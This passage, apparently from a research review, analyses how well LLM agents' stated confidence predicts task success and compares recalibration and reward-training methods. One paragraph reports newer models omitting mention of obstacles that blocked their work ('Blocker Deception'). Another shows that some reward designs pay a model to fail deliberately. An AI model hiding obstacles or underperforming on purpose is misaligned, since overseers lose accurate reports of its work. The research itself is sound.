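Average estimates fell during the work for all three models, a pattern the researchers call "cold feet", and Claude's fell below its actual success rate. Estimates dropped in 97% of Claude's attempts and 71% of GPT's. A drop was no reason to stop an attempt, because estimates fell about as much in successes as in failures, and the average estimates for the two groups stayed within 0.05 of each other. Claude's even fell slightly more in attempts that succeeded (by 0.46) than in attempts that failed (by 0.38).

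Calibration error (ECE) can fall without the estimates becoming more informative. GPT's ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.19 between the halfway and 75% points as its estimates moved closer to the base rate of 0.35, but its AUROC stayed near chance. Gemini's AUROC was higher, at 0.64, but this could easily be a chance result, since with only 22 successes the standard error is about 0.07.

Once the patch was finished, the estimated chances of success jumped, from 17% to 61% in Claude's case. The evaluator was now reading a patch instead of a record full of false starts, so the jump may be due to what it read rather than the stage of the work. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode option to the qutebrowser web browser. Before the work, the evaluator gave a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk as an exact setting name that would be hard to find without outside documentation. After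 reading a plausible patch, it gave 82%, but the patch failed.

All three models ranked tasks slightly better before the work than after it, despite having less information, but the differences are within the margin of error. GPT's 95% interval was 0.50 to 0.75 before and 0.46 to 0.70 after. At both points, each model's estimates had a worse Brier score than always giving that model's base rate. For GPT, the base rate would score 0.23, while its estimates scored 0.33 before the work and 0.40 after it.

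Checking with another company's model would not have helped much. Before work began, all three models made the same prediction about whether a task would succeed or fail in 87% of cases, and only 13% of these shared predictions were right. Bias towards a model's own patches does not explain the overestimates either. In a small test on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

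### Looking for bugs

Telling the evaluator to find bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. One failed patch to OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, was meant to make a new identifier appear in search results. The standard evaluator judged the one-line addition sensible and estimated an 85% chance that it worked. The bug-hunting evaluator read further, found that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and estimated 25%. Across the three models, the share of failed patches given at least a 70% chance of working fell from 72% to 45%. The longer search raised the cost per patch from $0.23 to $0.52.

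Lower estimates look better calibrated when most attempts fail, so the researchers checked whether the bug-finding prompt lowered estimates more for bad patches than for good ones. It lowered GPT's estimates nearly as much on good patches (0.11) as on bad ones (0.12). Simple recalibration of GPT's standard estimates worked better. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from reports to outcomes, cut their ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, while the ECE with the bug-finding prompt was 0.30.

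That error of 0.01 is probably too low. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would usually have a larger error on 100 new tasks, which suggests that the researchers fitted and scored the recalibration curve on the same tasks. Recalibration also doesn't change how the patches are ranked. With an AUROC of 0.58, calibrated estimates would be close to 0.35 for most patches, so they would be little help in deciding which patches a person should review.

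The bug-finding prompt may have helped the other two models tell bad patches from good ones. Gemini's estimates dropped by 0.18 on bad patches and 0.05 on good ones, and Claude's dropped by 0.16 and 0.08. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09), so a larger test is needed to check for a benefit.

### Web research

*Last Step Matters*, from August 2026, has far more data. The researchers ran five models with downloadable weights: Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-122B, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6. Each model attempted 646 questions eight times, for a total of about 26,000 runs. The questions came from BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, which ask for facts that are hard to find on the web, and from the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam. The agents could search the web and read pages, with a limit of 80 tool calls.

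The average AUROC of stated confidence was at most 0.60 halfway through a run, still below 0.70 at the 90% point, and 0.85 at the end. Signals based on token probabilities were weaker throughout. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway AUROC only to 0.62, and classifiers that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

Confidence was also far too high, averaging 77% halfway through the run against a success rate of 31%. The average had fallen to 65% by the end, but the change differed by outcome. Compared with the first 70% of the run, final confidence was 15 points higher in runs that ended with a correct answer and 6 points lower in the rest. Repair estimates, by contrast, changed in nearly the same way in successes and failures.

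### Changes of direction

The proposed explanation for the weak halfway results is path switching, where an agent drops one line of search and starts another. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched on the ambassador clue, then the Nobel clue, then both together, and its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches. The combined search led it to Francis L. Bartels, and it finished with 95% confidence. Its early confidence reports were about searches it had abandoned by then.

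The researchers detected switches by looking for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one in 87% of BrowseComp runs, and an average of 8.5 per run. A manual check showed that the method misses about a quarter of switches but almost never reports a false one. In the five steps before the last switch, confidence had almost no correlation with the result (below 0.15). Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5.

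Difficulty could produce the same pattern if hard questions both caused more switches and made confidence less informative. To check this, the researchers split GLM-4.7's BrowseComp questions into three groups by success rate. AUROC still rose after the last switch in every group, for example from 0.49 to 0.74 on the hardest questions. Difficulty therefore can't be the whole explanation, but timing might still explain the rise, because steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, where confidence is more informative. The last switch also can't be identified while the agent is still running.

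The wording of the question may also explain part of the result. In the main experiment, each report was about how useful the next step would be. The researchers also tried two prompts about whether the current path would succeed, with one model on the two BrowseComp sets, and confidence again predicted the outcome weakly early on and strongly at the end. But the current path can fail while the whole attempt succeeds. Suppose an agent has five independent leads, each with a 20% chance of working. It should report 0.20 for the current path and 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67 for the whole attempt. A prompt about the whole attempt would let the agent account for future changes of direction, and its answers might predict the outcome better.

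A separate monitor predicted outcomes somewhat better than the agent did midway through a run, but worse at the end. GLM-5.1 read the first part of GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs and looked for warning signs such as repeated failed searches. At the halfway point, its AUROC was 0.680, against 0.560 for the agent's own confidence. At the end, the monitor scored 0.806 and the agent 0.933. Some of the monitor's midway advantage may come from run length. The first half of a long run is also long, so if long runs fail more often, as they did in Lin and colleagues' HotpotQA data, the monitor could use length to help predict failure.

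### Command-line tasks

The researchers expected early confidence to be more informative when actions have lasting effects, and tested this on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Commands can change files and make it harder to start again, whereas an agent that abandons a web search loses only time.

| Model | Web research, halfway | Web research, end | Command line, halfway | Command line, end |
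|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.594 | 0.852 | 0.717 | 0.789 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.585 | 0.851 | 0.781 | 0.866 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.583 | 0.855 | 0.655 | 0.851 |

Halfway through a run, AUROC was higher on the command line for all three models. Agents also changed direction less often there, in 50% of runs and 2.1 times per run on average. Both results fit the explanation, but there are other possible explanations. Commands often return error messages, which are more direct evidence of trouble than an unhelpful web page. The 89 tasks may also differ more obviously in difficulty, which would raise a pooled AUROC from the first step onward. Computing AUROC within each task would test this.

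### Search tools and code tools

The fourth study, *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, January 2026), compared attempts with and without a tool in a pilot with one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The model answered questions from memory, with a tool that the prompt described, and with a tool that it had learned to use through reinforcement learning. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. Xuan and colleagues then averaged the model's confidence in its answers to the questions it got wrong in all three ways.

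| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool, from the prompt | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. A search almost always returns something, and the model can mistake pages that share words with the question for evidence. Faulty code often stops with an error message that indicates a problem.

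This is plausible, but the pilot changed the subject along with the tool. It had no mathematics questions with search and no factual questions with code. The model also started out more confident in its wrong mathematics answers, so its confidence had more room to fall. When the prompt merely described the interpreter, accuracy on MATH-500 dropped from 63.4% to 48.6%, so some of the lost confidence may come from the model using the tool badly.

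The measure also covers only wrong answers, so a model that lowered its confidence in every answer by the same amount would appear to improve without getting any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model was still poorly calibrated after training with the code interpreter. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.69 on both AIME exams, compared with 0.53 on Natural Questions after training with search. Xuan and colleagues then trained agents with rewards for calibration, using models of up to 7 billion parameters, and they note that the effect of tools in larger models is unknown.

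### Why confidence rises in one study and falls in another

The four studies used the word "confidence" for reports from different sources, about different events, at different times.

| Study | Who reports | Event | When | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barkan and colleagues | The working agent | The agent resolves the issue with its remaining calls | After every tool call | Rises in Claude Sonnet models, falls in GPT-4o |
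| *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* | A second agent on the same model | The repair succeeds | Before, at 25%, 50% and 75%, and after | Falls during the work, higher afterwards |
| *Last Step Matters* | The working agent | The next step brings useful information | At every step, grouped by percentage of final length | Falls overall, rises in successful runs |
| Xuan and colleagues | The working agent | The answer is correct | Once per question | Higher with search and lower with code, for wrong answers |

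Some of the difference may come from who made the reports. Barkan and colleagues' agents could see their own earlier numbers and were committed to the repair they were working on. The evaluator in the SWE-bench Pro tests was seeing each record for the first time, and the record showed an unfinished repair with all its failed commands. Measuring this effect would require collecting both kinds of report on the same attempts, using the same question.

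The tasks differed too. On SWE-bench Pro, the three models failed 65% to 78% of the time, and the repairs involved several files, so much may still have been uncertain three quarters of the way through. The models also came from different generations.

The timing of the reports can reverse the trend by itself. Suppose every agent reports 0.7 a quarter of the way through, 0.6 halfway, 0.5 at three quarters and 0.9 when it submits. Half of the attempts take 20 calls and half take 40. If a researcher averages the reports at 25%, 50% and 75% of each attempt, confidence falls steadily from 0.7 to 0.6 to 0.5. If another researcher averages them after 10, 20, 30 and 40 calls and carries the last report of finished attempts forward, as Barkan and colleagues did, the averages are 0.65, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.90, an overall rise. The average after 20 calls is 0.75 because half of the attempts have ended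 at 0.9 and the other half are at 0.6.

Real agents may well behave like this, since estimates in the SWE-bench Pro tests were much higher for a finished patch than for a repair in progress. The trends in the two repair studies are therefore compatible, but the published averages are not enough to confirm that timing is why they differ.

### Why the last report works better in research than in repair

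Confidence reported after the work had an AUROC of 0.85 in web research but only 0.51 to 0.58 in the SWE-bench Pro tests with the standard prompt. The tasks differ in what can be checked. A research agent that has found the right person can compare that person with every clue in the question, and if it has found no one, its answer is a guess. A code repair has to pass tests that the agent cannot see, and the SWE-bench Pro evaluator could not run the code. The research agents also reported on their own searches, while the evaluator judged a patch without having done the work.

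Differences in question difficulty probably also raise the pooled research figure. They can't be the main reason for the late jump from 0.60 to 0.85, though, because the questions were just as hard halfway through.

Other tests confirm that confidence during the work is a weak signal. In August 2026, Lin and colleagues reported on four models in three experiments with limits of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. On recorded attempts in ALFWorld, WebShop and TextWorld (a set of text adventures), Hathidara found that a Qwen2.5-7B agent's step confidence was near chance before calibration training.

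### Self-reports from late-2026 models

Newer models have replaced most of those in the four studies, and the studies give little reason to assume that confidence reports become more reliable as models become more capable. Barkan and colleagues found that newer Claude models were less overconfident about single-step coding tasks, but found no such trend in the GPT and Llama families. In *Last Step Matters*, Kimi K2.6 had the highest success rate (62%) and the highest halfway AUROC (0.671), but DeepSeek-V3.2 had the second-highest success rate (50%) and the lowest AUROC (0.561). Smolin and Wilder's favourable results for GPT-5.6 Terra concern single decisions, not the steps of a long task.

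The latest evidence concerns agents' written accounts of their work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compared the two new models with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The new models performed about the same on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the subject under the heading "Blocker Deception".

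An omission of this kind can mislead even a careful evaluator's confidence check. Suppose the shop agent cannot open the invoice file and submits its repair with a summary that mentions only the corrected cart. An evaluator that reads only the summary has no reason to doubt the repair, because the failed attempt to open the file appears only in the record of commands.

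## How to correct miscalibrated reports

Most of the agents tested so far reported confidence far above their success rates, and many agents' reports barely distinguished successful attempts from failed ones. A developer can use past attempts with known outcomes to adjust the reported confidence toward the actual success rate. To make the reports better at distinguishing successes from failures, the developer has to add information that the reports lack or train the agent to report differently.

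### Converting reports into success rates

The simplest corrections convert each reported confidence c into a new value without changing the agent. Two of the three common methods work on the log-odds of c, logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)).

| Method | Conversion | What the data must determine |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Divide the log-odds by T | One number |
| Platt scaling | Multiply the log-odds by a, then add b | Two numbers |
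| Isotonic regression | Use the non-decreasing step function that fits the outcomes best | The height of every step |

All three methods need past reports with their outcomes, from attempts like the ones the agent will make next. Reports of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so the developer has to change them to values slightly above 0 or below 1 before using the first two methods.

In the invented set of 100 attempts used earlier to explain the scores, reports of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 came true 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Isotonic regression converts them to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Platt scaling, with fitted values a = 0.559 and b = −1.254, gives 0.49, 0.31 and 0.19. Temperature scaling fails because dividing log-odds by a positive number can't move a report across 0.5, so 0.7 can't become 0.3. The best fit here is an infinite temperature, which turns every report into 0.5 and erases the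 ranking.

This limit matters for agents that usually fail, and it probably explains some results for small models on factual questions. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) fitted each correction to half of the stated confidences and computed the expected calibration error (ECE) on the other half.

| Model and questions | Uncorrected | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.075 |
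| Qwen2.5-3B, NQ-Open | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.054 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQ-Open | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.036 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.078 |

An overconfident model with a calibration error above 0.5 must be wrong on more than half of the questions. In the first three rows, the model's reported confidence therefore had to fall from above 0.5 to below it to match its success rate. Temperature scaling was enough on MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

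Isotonic regression did worse than Platt scaling in all four rows, but *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that it often gave the largest improvement on mathematics questions. Which method works better may depend on the amount of data. According to *Labels in Extremes* (2024), isotonic regression can be very effective with enough data but overfits small samples, whereas Platt scaling fits only two parameters. Platt scaling is limited by its fixed shape, and the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) includes a case where it made calibration worse in several regions.

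Estimating even two numbers requires a fair amount of data. With the 100 attempts above, the 95% interval for the corrected value of a 0.9 report is about 0.35 to 0.64.

### Why the ranking stays the same

AUROC depends only on how the reports rank the attempts. If the slope *a* is positive, Platt scaling keeps the reports in the same order, so AUROC cannot change. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted Platt scaling to 22 combinations of model and task, and the slope was positive in all of them. A negative slope would reverse the ranking, which would improve AUROC only if the reports ranked attempts worse than chance.

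Isotonic regression can merge neighbouring values. For example, if attempts rated 0.7 succeeded more often than attempts rated 0.9, it would give both groups the same corrected value. Such ties can shift AUROC slightly, but no correction based only on the reported value can separate two attempts with the same value. This severely limits what correction can do for an agent that reports 0.95 most of the time.

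A developer could add a term for the step number to Platt scaling, so that a report of 0.8 gets a different corrected value at step 2 than at step 20. This would address the problem Lin and colleagues found on HotpotQA, where one correction for all steps left large errors at individual steps. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) instead groups similar samples and fits a separate Platt correction to each group, because a single correction assumes that errors are uniform across the task. This method needs enough outcomes in each group to fit that group's correction.

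### When the tasks change

A correction fitted to one set of tasks can fail on another simply because the success rate differs. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) cites research on this problem, called label shift, and on ways to correct for it.

Suppose the agent from the example moves to harder tasks, where it succeeds 10% of the time instead of 36%, and that successes and failures still produce the same mix of reports as before. The old correction converts a report of 0.9 to 0.5, but such reports now come true only about 17% of the time. The developer can repair this by adding

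ln[(0.10 / 0.90) / (0.36 / 0.64)] = −1.62

to b. This requires only an estimate of the new success rate, so it takes fewer graded attempts than a new fit. If the agent also reports differently on the new tasks, for example because a search tool makes it more confident in wrong answers, the developer has to fit the correction again.

### Using the whole trajectory

A correction can improve the ranking if it uses more of what happened during the attempt. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, introduced Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which predicts success from the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote. It condenses them into 48 features of four types:

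- how the probabilities change from step to step
- how much they vary within a step
- their values in the first and last steps
- the number of steps and their length in tokens

HTC converts the features into a probability with a logistic regression, the same kind of model as Platt scaling but with 48 inputs. A reduced version drops the features that add little. HTC needs token probabilities and a finished trajectory, so in this form it can help decide whether to accept a result but not whether to stop an attempt early.

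Zhang and colleagues tested HTC on eight benchmarks with agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B. The table compares the reduced version with two baselines on short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC.

| Method | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121, 0.655 | 0.454, 0.593 | 0.656, 0.614 |
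| Token probability of last step, temperature-scaled | 0.071, 0.698 | 0.139, 0.610 | 0.436, 0.628 |
| HTC, reduced | 0.068, 0.752 | 0.102, 0.706 | 0.031, 0.644 |

The ranking improved clearly on SimpleQA and GPQA. The large fall in ECE on HLE is less impressive. The scores for temperature scaling imply that only about 10% of the attempts succeeded, and temperature scaling cannot lower high reports to that rate. HTC can because its regression includes a constant like Platt scaling's b, so Platt scaling would have been a fairer baseline. HTC's Brier score was 0.090, the same score that reporting 0.10 for every attempt would get at a 10% success rate.

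The transfer tests show that a model can still rank attempts well on a new dataset when its confidence level is wrong. A reduced HTC model trained on SimpleQA worked about as well on HotpotQA as one trained there, with an ECE of 0.070 against 0.082. When Zhang and colleagues trained the reduced model on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro and applied it to HLE, its AUROC was 0.645, almost the same as the 0.644 from training on HLE. But its ECE was 0.504 instead of 0.031. They attribute the failure to differences in how agents reason about the two kinds of question. Since the ranking was still as good, re-estimating the constant on a few dozen HLE attempts might have removed most of the calibration error.

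A general version, trained on seven benchmarks, had an ECE of 0.118 on GAIA, a set of tasks for assistants that use tools. This was better than the 0.142 of a version trained on GAIA, but the general version was worse at ranking attempts (0.647 against 0.686). Its Brier score was 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. A developer with a new kind of task could start with such a model, but should collect outcomes before relying on its probabilities.

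### Learning from similar actions

*Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrects a different kind of report, an estimate of the probability that an action will advance the task. A critic, which is a second call to the same language model, makes this estimate before the agent carries out the action, so it cannot use the action's result. Advancing the task is closer to step correctness than to the success of the attempt.

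The Critic Experience Bank (CEB) gives the critic examples from earlier attempts. After an attempt ends, a language model reads the whole record five times and labels each action as productive or unproductive by majority vote. The bank stores the task, the situation, the action, what happened next, the label and the critic's original confidence. When the agent proposes a new action, CEB uses word overlap to retrieve the two most similar productive cases and the two most similar unproductive cases. The critic reads these before giving its estimate, and it also receives a warning if the agent is repeating a recent action.

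If the shop agent were about to submit a repair after checking only one file, the critic's input might include an earlier submission that failed for this reason, along with the 0.9 the critic gave it. No one has to grade steps by hand, and the critic's weights don't change.

The table shows results with GPT-5.4, measured against labels from fixed rules, such as whether an action matched a reference solution. The baseline is the same model reasoning about the proposed action without past cases. Each cell lists ECE, then AUROC.

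| Benchmark | Reasoning alone | With CEB |
|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web (recorded web tasks) | 0.459, 0.596 | 0.176, 0.704 |
| Mind2Web-Live (live websites) | 0.412, 0.608 | 0.171, 0.764 |
| AMEX (phone apps) | 0.199, 0.765 | 0.183, 0.776 |
| InterCode-Bash (command line) | 0.339, 0.524 | 0.254, 0.635 |

CEB also had the best or equal-best scores with GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-Next. The bank accounts for only part of the gain over the baseline. On Mind2Web, the CEB critic without its bank had an ECE of 0.318 and an AUROC of 0.672. Adding the bank nearly halved the ECE but raised the AUROC only to 0.704, so most of the improvement in ranking came from the rest of the method. Bad examples in the bank were important, as ECE rose from 0.176 to 0.241 when it held only productive cases.

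The probabilities were still too high. In one Mind2Web test, 19.4% of steps were correct. Always forecasting that rate would give a Brier score of 0.156, where lower is better, and CEB's scores on Mind2Web ranged from 0.169 to 0.294. The rules for grading steps may be part of the reason, because they reject valid actions that differ from the reference. When a more permissive language model judged the steps, CEB with GPT-5.4 reached an ECE of 0.076 and an AUROC of 0.835.

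On Mind2Web, the labels the model assigned after the fact were a good substitute for the rule-based ones, and a bank with the rule-based labels had an ECE of 0.169. The difference was larger on AMEX (0.154 against 0.183). Zeng and colleagues could measure this gap only because they had reference labels. In deployment, a model that repeatedly mistakes a harmful action for a productive one would fill the bank with misleading precedents.

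### Why rewarding correctness alone leads to overconfidence

The remaining methods train the model to give better reports. Standard reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p whatever confidence the model states. The model therefore gains no reward by reporting doubt, and it can expect less reward for admitting ignorance than for a guess with a 2% chance of being right.

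Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured how rewarding only correctness affects calibration. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, some of which lacked the passages needed to answer them. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those with above-average rewards for the group. Rewarding correctness alone raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%. Afterwards, the model's ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, the same as for a model that reports 100% confidence in every answer and is right 63% of the time. Its AUROC was 0.50. On six other datasets, accuracy barely changed, but ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

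### Adding a penalty for confidence errors

Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), the method that Damani and colleagues propose, subtracts the squared confidence error from the reward for correctness:

reward = Y − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (c − p)², as for any forecast, so the expected reward is

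p − p(1 − p) − (c − p)² = p² − (c − p)².

The expected reward is highest at c = p, so the model does best by stating the true probability, which earns it p² on average. Because p² grows with p, the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. This isn't always true if the log score is used as the penalty. The best expected reward is then p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is −0.19 at p = 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, so the model would do better to fail on purpose unless it had at least about a 65% chance of being right.

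On HotpotQA, RLCR cut ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, with accuracy almost unchanged at 62.1%. A separate classifier trained to judge the correctness-trained model's answers came close, with an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66. On the six unfamiliar datasets, RLCR ranked answers clearly better than the classifier (AUROC of 0.68 against 0.58) and had a slightly lower ECE (0.21 against 0.24), though 0.21 is still large. On mathematics, both had an ECE of 0.10, but the classifier ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67.

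RLCR models also write an analysis of their uncertainty before stating their confidence, but most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-trained model for the same analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

### When failing safely pays too well

RLCR gives right and wrong answers the same reward, 0, when the reported confidence is 0. This weakens the incentive to solve hard tasks, because a model that usually fails can get almost as much reward by reporting 0 as by improving. If p is the chance of success, the best expected reward is p², so raising p from 0.05 to 0.10 adds only 0.0075, compared with 0.05 when the reward is for correctness alone.

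Xuan and colleagues saw accuracy collapse in this way when they trained search agents with RLCR. One of the two remedies they tried was to multiply the squared error by λ = 1/3, which makes the best expected reward p − λp(1 − p). Near p = 0, this reward grows with p at a rate of 1 − λ, so the incentive to improve is 2/3 as strong as under the plain reward. Under RLCR, that incentive falls to zero.

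The other was the Margin-Separated Calibration Reward (MSCR):

- a right answer earns 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − c)²)
- a wrong answer earns −β₂c²

Every right answer earns at least 1 and no wrong answer earns more than 0. The derivative of the expected reward with respect to c is 2pβ₁(1 − c) − 2(1 − p)β₂c, and setting it to zero gives

c = β₁p / (β₁p + β₂(1 − p)).

For p strictly between 0 and 1, the best report equals p only if β₁ = β₂, so unequal weights train the agent to misreport its confidence. For an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, the best report is 0.67 if β₁ is twice β₂ and 0.33 if β₂ is twice β₁.

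With equal weights β, the MSCR reward equals (1 + β)[Y − λ(c − Y)²], where λ = β/(1 + β). This is the first remedy's reward multiplied by a constant, with λ as the weight on the confidence error. At β = 0.5, λ is 1/3. MSCR protects accuracy through this lower weight on the confidence error.

The results for Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions were:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
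| Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.519 | 0.600 |
| Correctness only, then temperature scaling | 43.1% | 0.500 | 0.489 | 0.600 |
| RLCR (λ = 1) | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.941 |
| λ = 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.313 | 0.677 |
| MSCR | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.699 |

RLCR achieved excellent calibration but halved the number of right answers. The loss of accuracy varied between models. With RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B became more accurate on Natural Questions, but its accuracy on SimpleQA-verified, a set of unfamiliar factual questions, fell from 40.7% to 24.4%. With MSCR, its accuracy on SimpleQA-verified was 40.9%.

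MSCR improved the ranking, which temperature scaling could not do, but its probabilities remained poor. Always predicting 0.455 would give a Brier score of 0.248 on Natural Questions, better than MSCR's 0.303. A constant forecast beat MSCR for all three models on both training datasets, but MSCR did better for all three on SimpleQA-verified. Xuan and colleagues set the temperature at 1.5 instead of fitting it, so their comparison is weak evidence of how well a fitted correction would have worked.

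When the 3B model used a code interpreter instead of search, MSCR reduced its ECE from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500, but only from 0.692 to 0.573 on the much harder AIME 2024. RLCR and MSCR both score one report about a finished answer, so neither trains an agent to update its confidence as it works.

### Rewarding confidence during reasoning

Reinforcement Learning with Confidence Margin (RLCM) extends the training signal to intermediate points in the reasoning. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, applied it to a 7B Qwen model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. They cut off the model's reasoning at several points, had it answer immediately several times from each point, and recorded the share of correct answers. They trained a small probe to predict this share from the model's activations. This share estimates the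 model's chance of being right if it stops at that point, which can be much lower than its chance if it continues.

The total reward is the reward for a correct final answer plus 0.1 times a margin. The margin is the probe's average confidence at points where at least half of the forced answers were right, minus its average confidence at the other points. For example, if the probe gives 0.8 and 0.6 at two points of the first kind and 0.3 at one of the second, the margin is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, which adds 0.04 to the reward.

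Calibration comes from the probe's separate training with the log score. The margin encourages the model to reason in a way that makes good and bad points easier to tell apart. On its own, it does not reward calibration, since it is largest when the probe gives 1 at the good points and 0 at the bad ones.

Across five mathematics benchmarks, RLCM had an accuracy of 61.8% and an ECE of 0.091, while training for correctness alone gave an accuracy of 62.1% and an ECE of 0.130. RLCR had an ECE of 0.189, but it used stated confidence while the other two used probes, so the difference may come from the training reward, the source of the confidence number, or both. On MATH-500, RLCR had a lower ECE than RLCM, at 0.065 against 0.133.

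A cleaner comparison used the same probe and changed only the reward. On AIME 2025, penalising squared error in the final confidence gave an ECE of 0.317. Penalising squared error at intermediate points gave 0.171, and the margin reward gave 0.123. On AIME 2024, the three rewards gave 0.224, 0.064 and 0.061, so nearly all of the gain came from scoring the intermediate points. The model had no tools in these tests, and its environment never changed.

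### Scoring every step against the outcome

In October 2026, Hathidara applied a calibration reward to agents that act in an environment. With each action, the agent states the probability c that the whole attempt will succeed. After the attempt ends, each step earns 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is now the attempt's outcome. The best report at each step is therefore the probability of success given the history available at that point. Collecting these labels requires no extra attempts, because reinforcement learning runs the attempts anyway.

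The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on household tasks in ALFWorld, with six attempts per task in each round. Training rewarded an attempt for doing better than the other attempts at the same task, and a step for a better confidence score than the group's average. The experiment tested four versions of the reward, with one training run each. None used the squared error alone. Two added a term that keeps reports from collapsing to 0 or 1, and the other two added a term that rewards distance from the group's average confidence. A control run rewarded task success and the correct reply format but not calibration.

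ECE over all steps fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, but was 0.429 in the control. Task success barely changed, from 20.1% before training to between 18.9% and 20.3% after.

Much of the fall in ECE came from learning the base rate. Failed attempts took more steps than successful ones, so only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. The untrained agent's average report was 0.475, and training lowered it to between 0.082 and 0.163. A constant forecast of 0.057 would have a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored 0.044 to 0.054. Over the first three steps, where the base rate was 20.1%, the trained agents scored 0.137 to 0.157, slightly better than the 0.161 of a constant forecast.

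The first of these terms also explains part of the remaining error. It adds 0.1 × 4c(1 − c) to the reward, which favours reports near 0.5. In the simpler of the two versions that used it, the expected reward is highest at c = (p + 0.2) / 1.4. For a step with a 5.7% chance of success, that is a report of 0.18, and the agent's average was 0.16. The two versions with the other term had average reports of about 0.08 and less than half the ECE.

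### Which part of the ranking improved

AUROC rose too, but almost entirely because the agent became better at recognising hard tasks.

| AUROC on ALFWorld | Before training | After training, four versions |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, first step | 0.562 | 0.642–0.700 |
| Pooled, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Between tasks, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Within tasks, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |
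| Pooled, all steps | 0.740 | 0.742–0.799 |
| Step number alone, all steps | 0.817 | 0.827–0.845 |

Hathidara chose in advance to use the within-task score over the first three steps as the main test, and no version improved that score. On the tasks where both the trained and the untrained agent had mixed results, the estimates fell slightly, though each comparison had only 7 to 13 such tasks. The between-task gain was statistically significant in just one version.

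The improvement was already present at the first step. In a separate check, the untrained agent reported exactly 0.50 at the first step of all 64 tasks when it always chose its most likely reply. After training, its first report varied with the task, before any action had returned a result. But that report still did not distinguish attempts that would succeed from attempts at the same task that would fail.

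Across all steps, ranking by step number still worked better than ranking by the trained agent's confidence. But the agent's reports add information over the first three steps, where the step number doesn't help.

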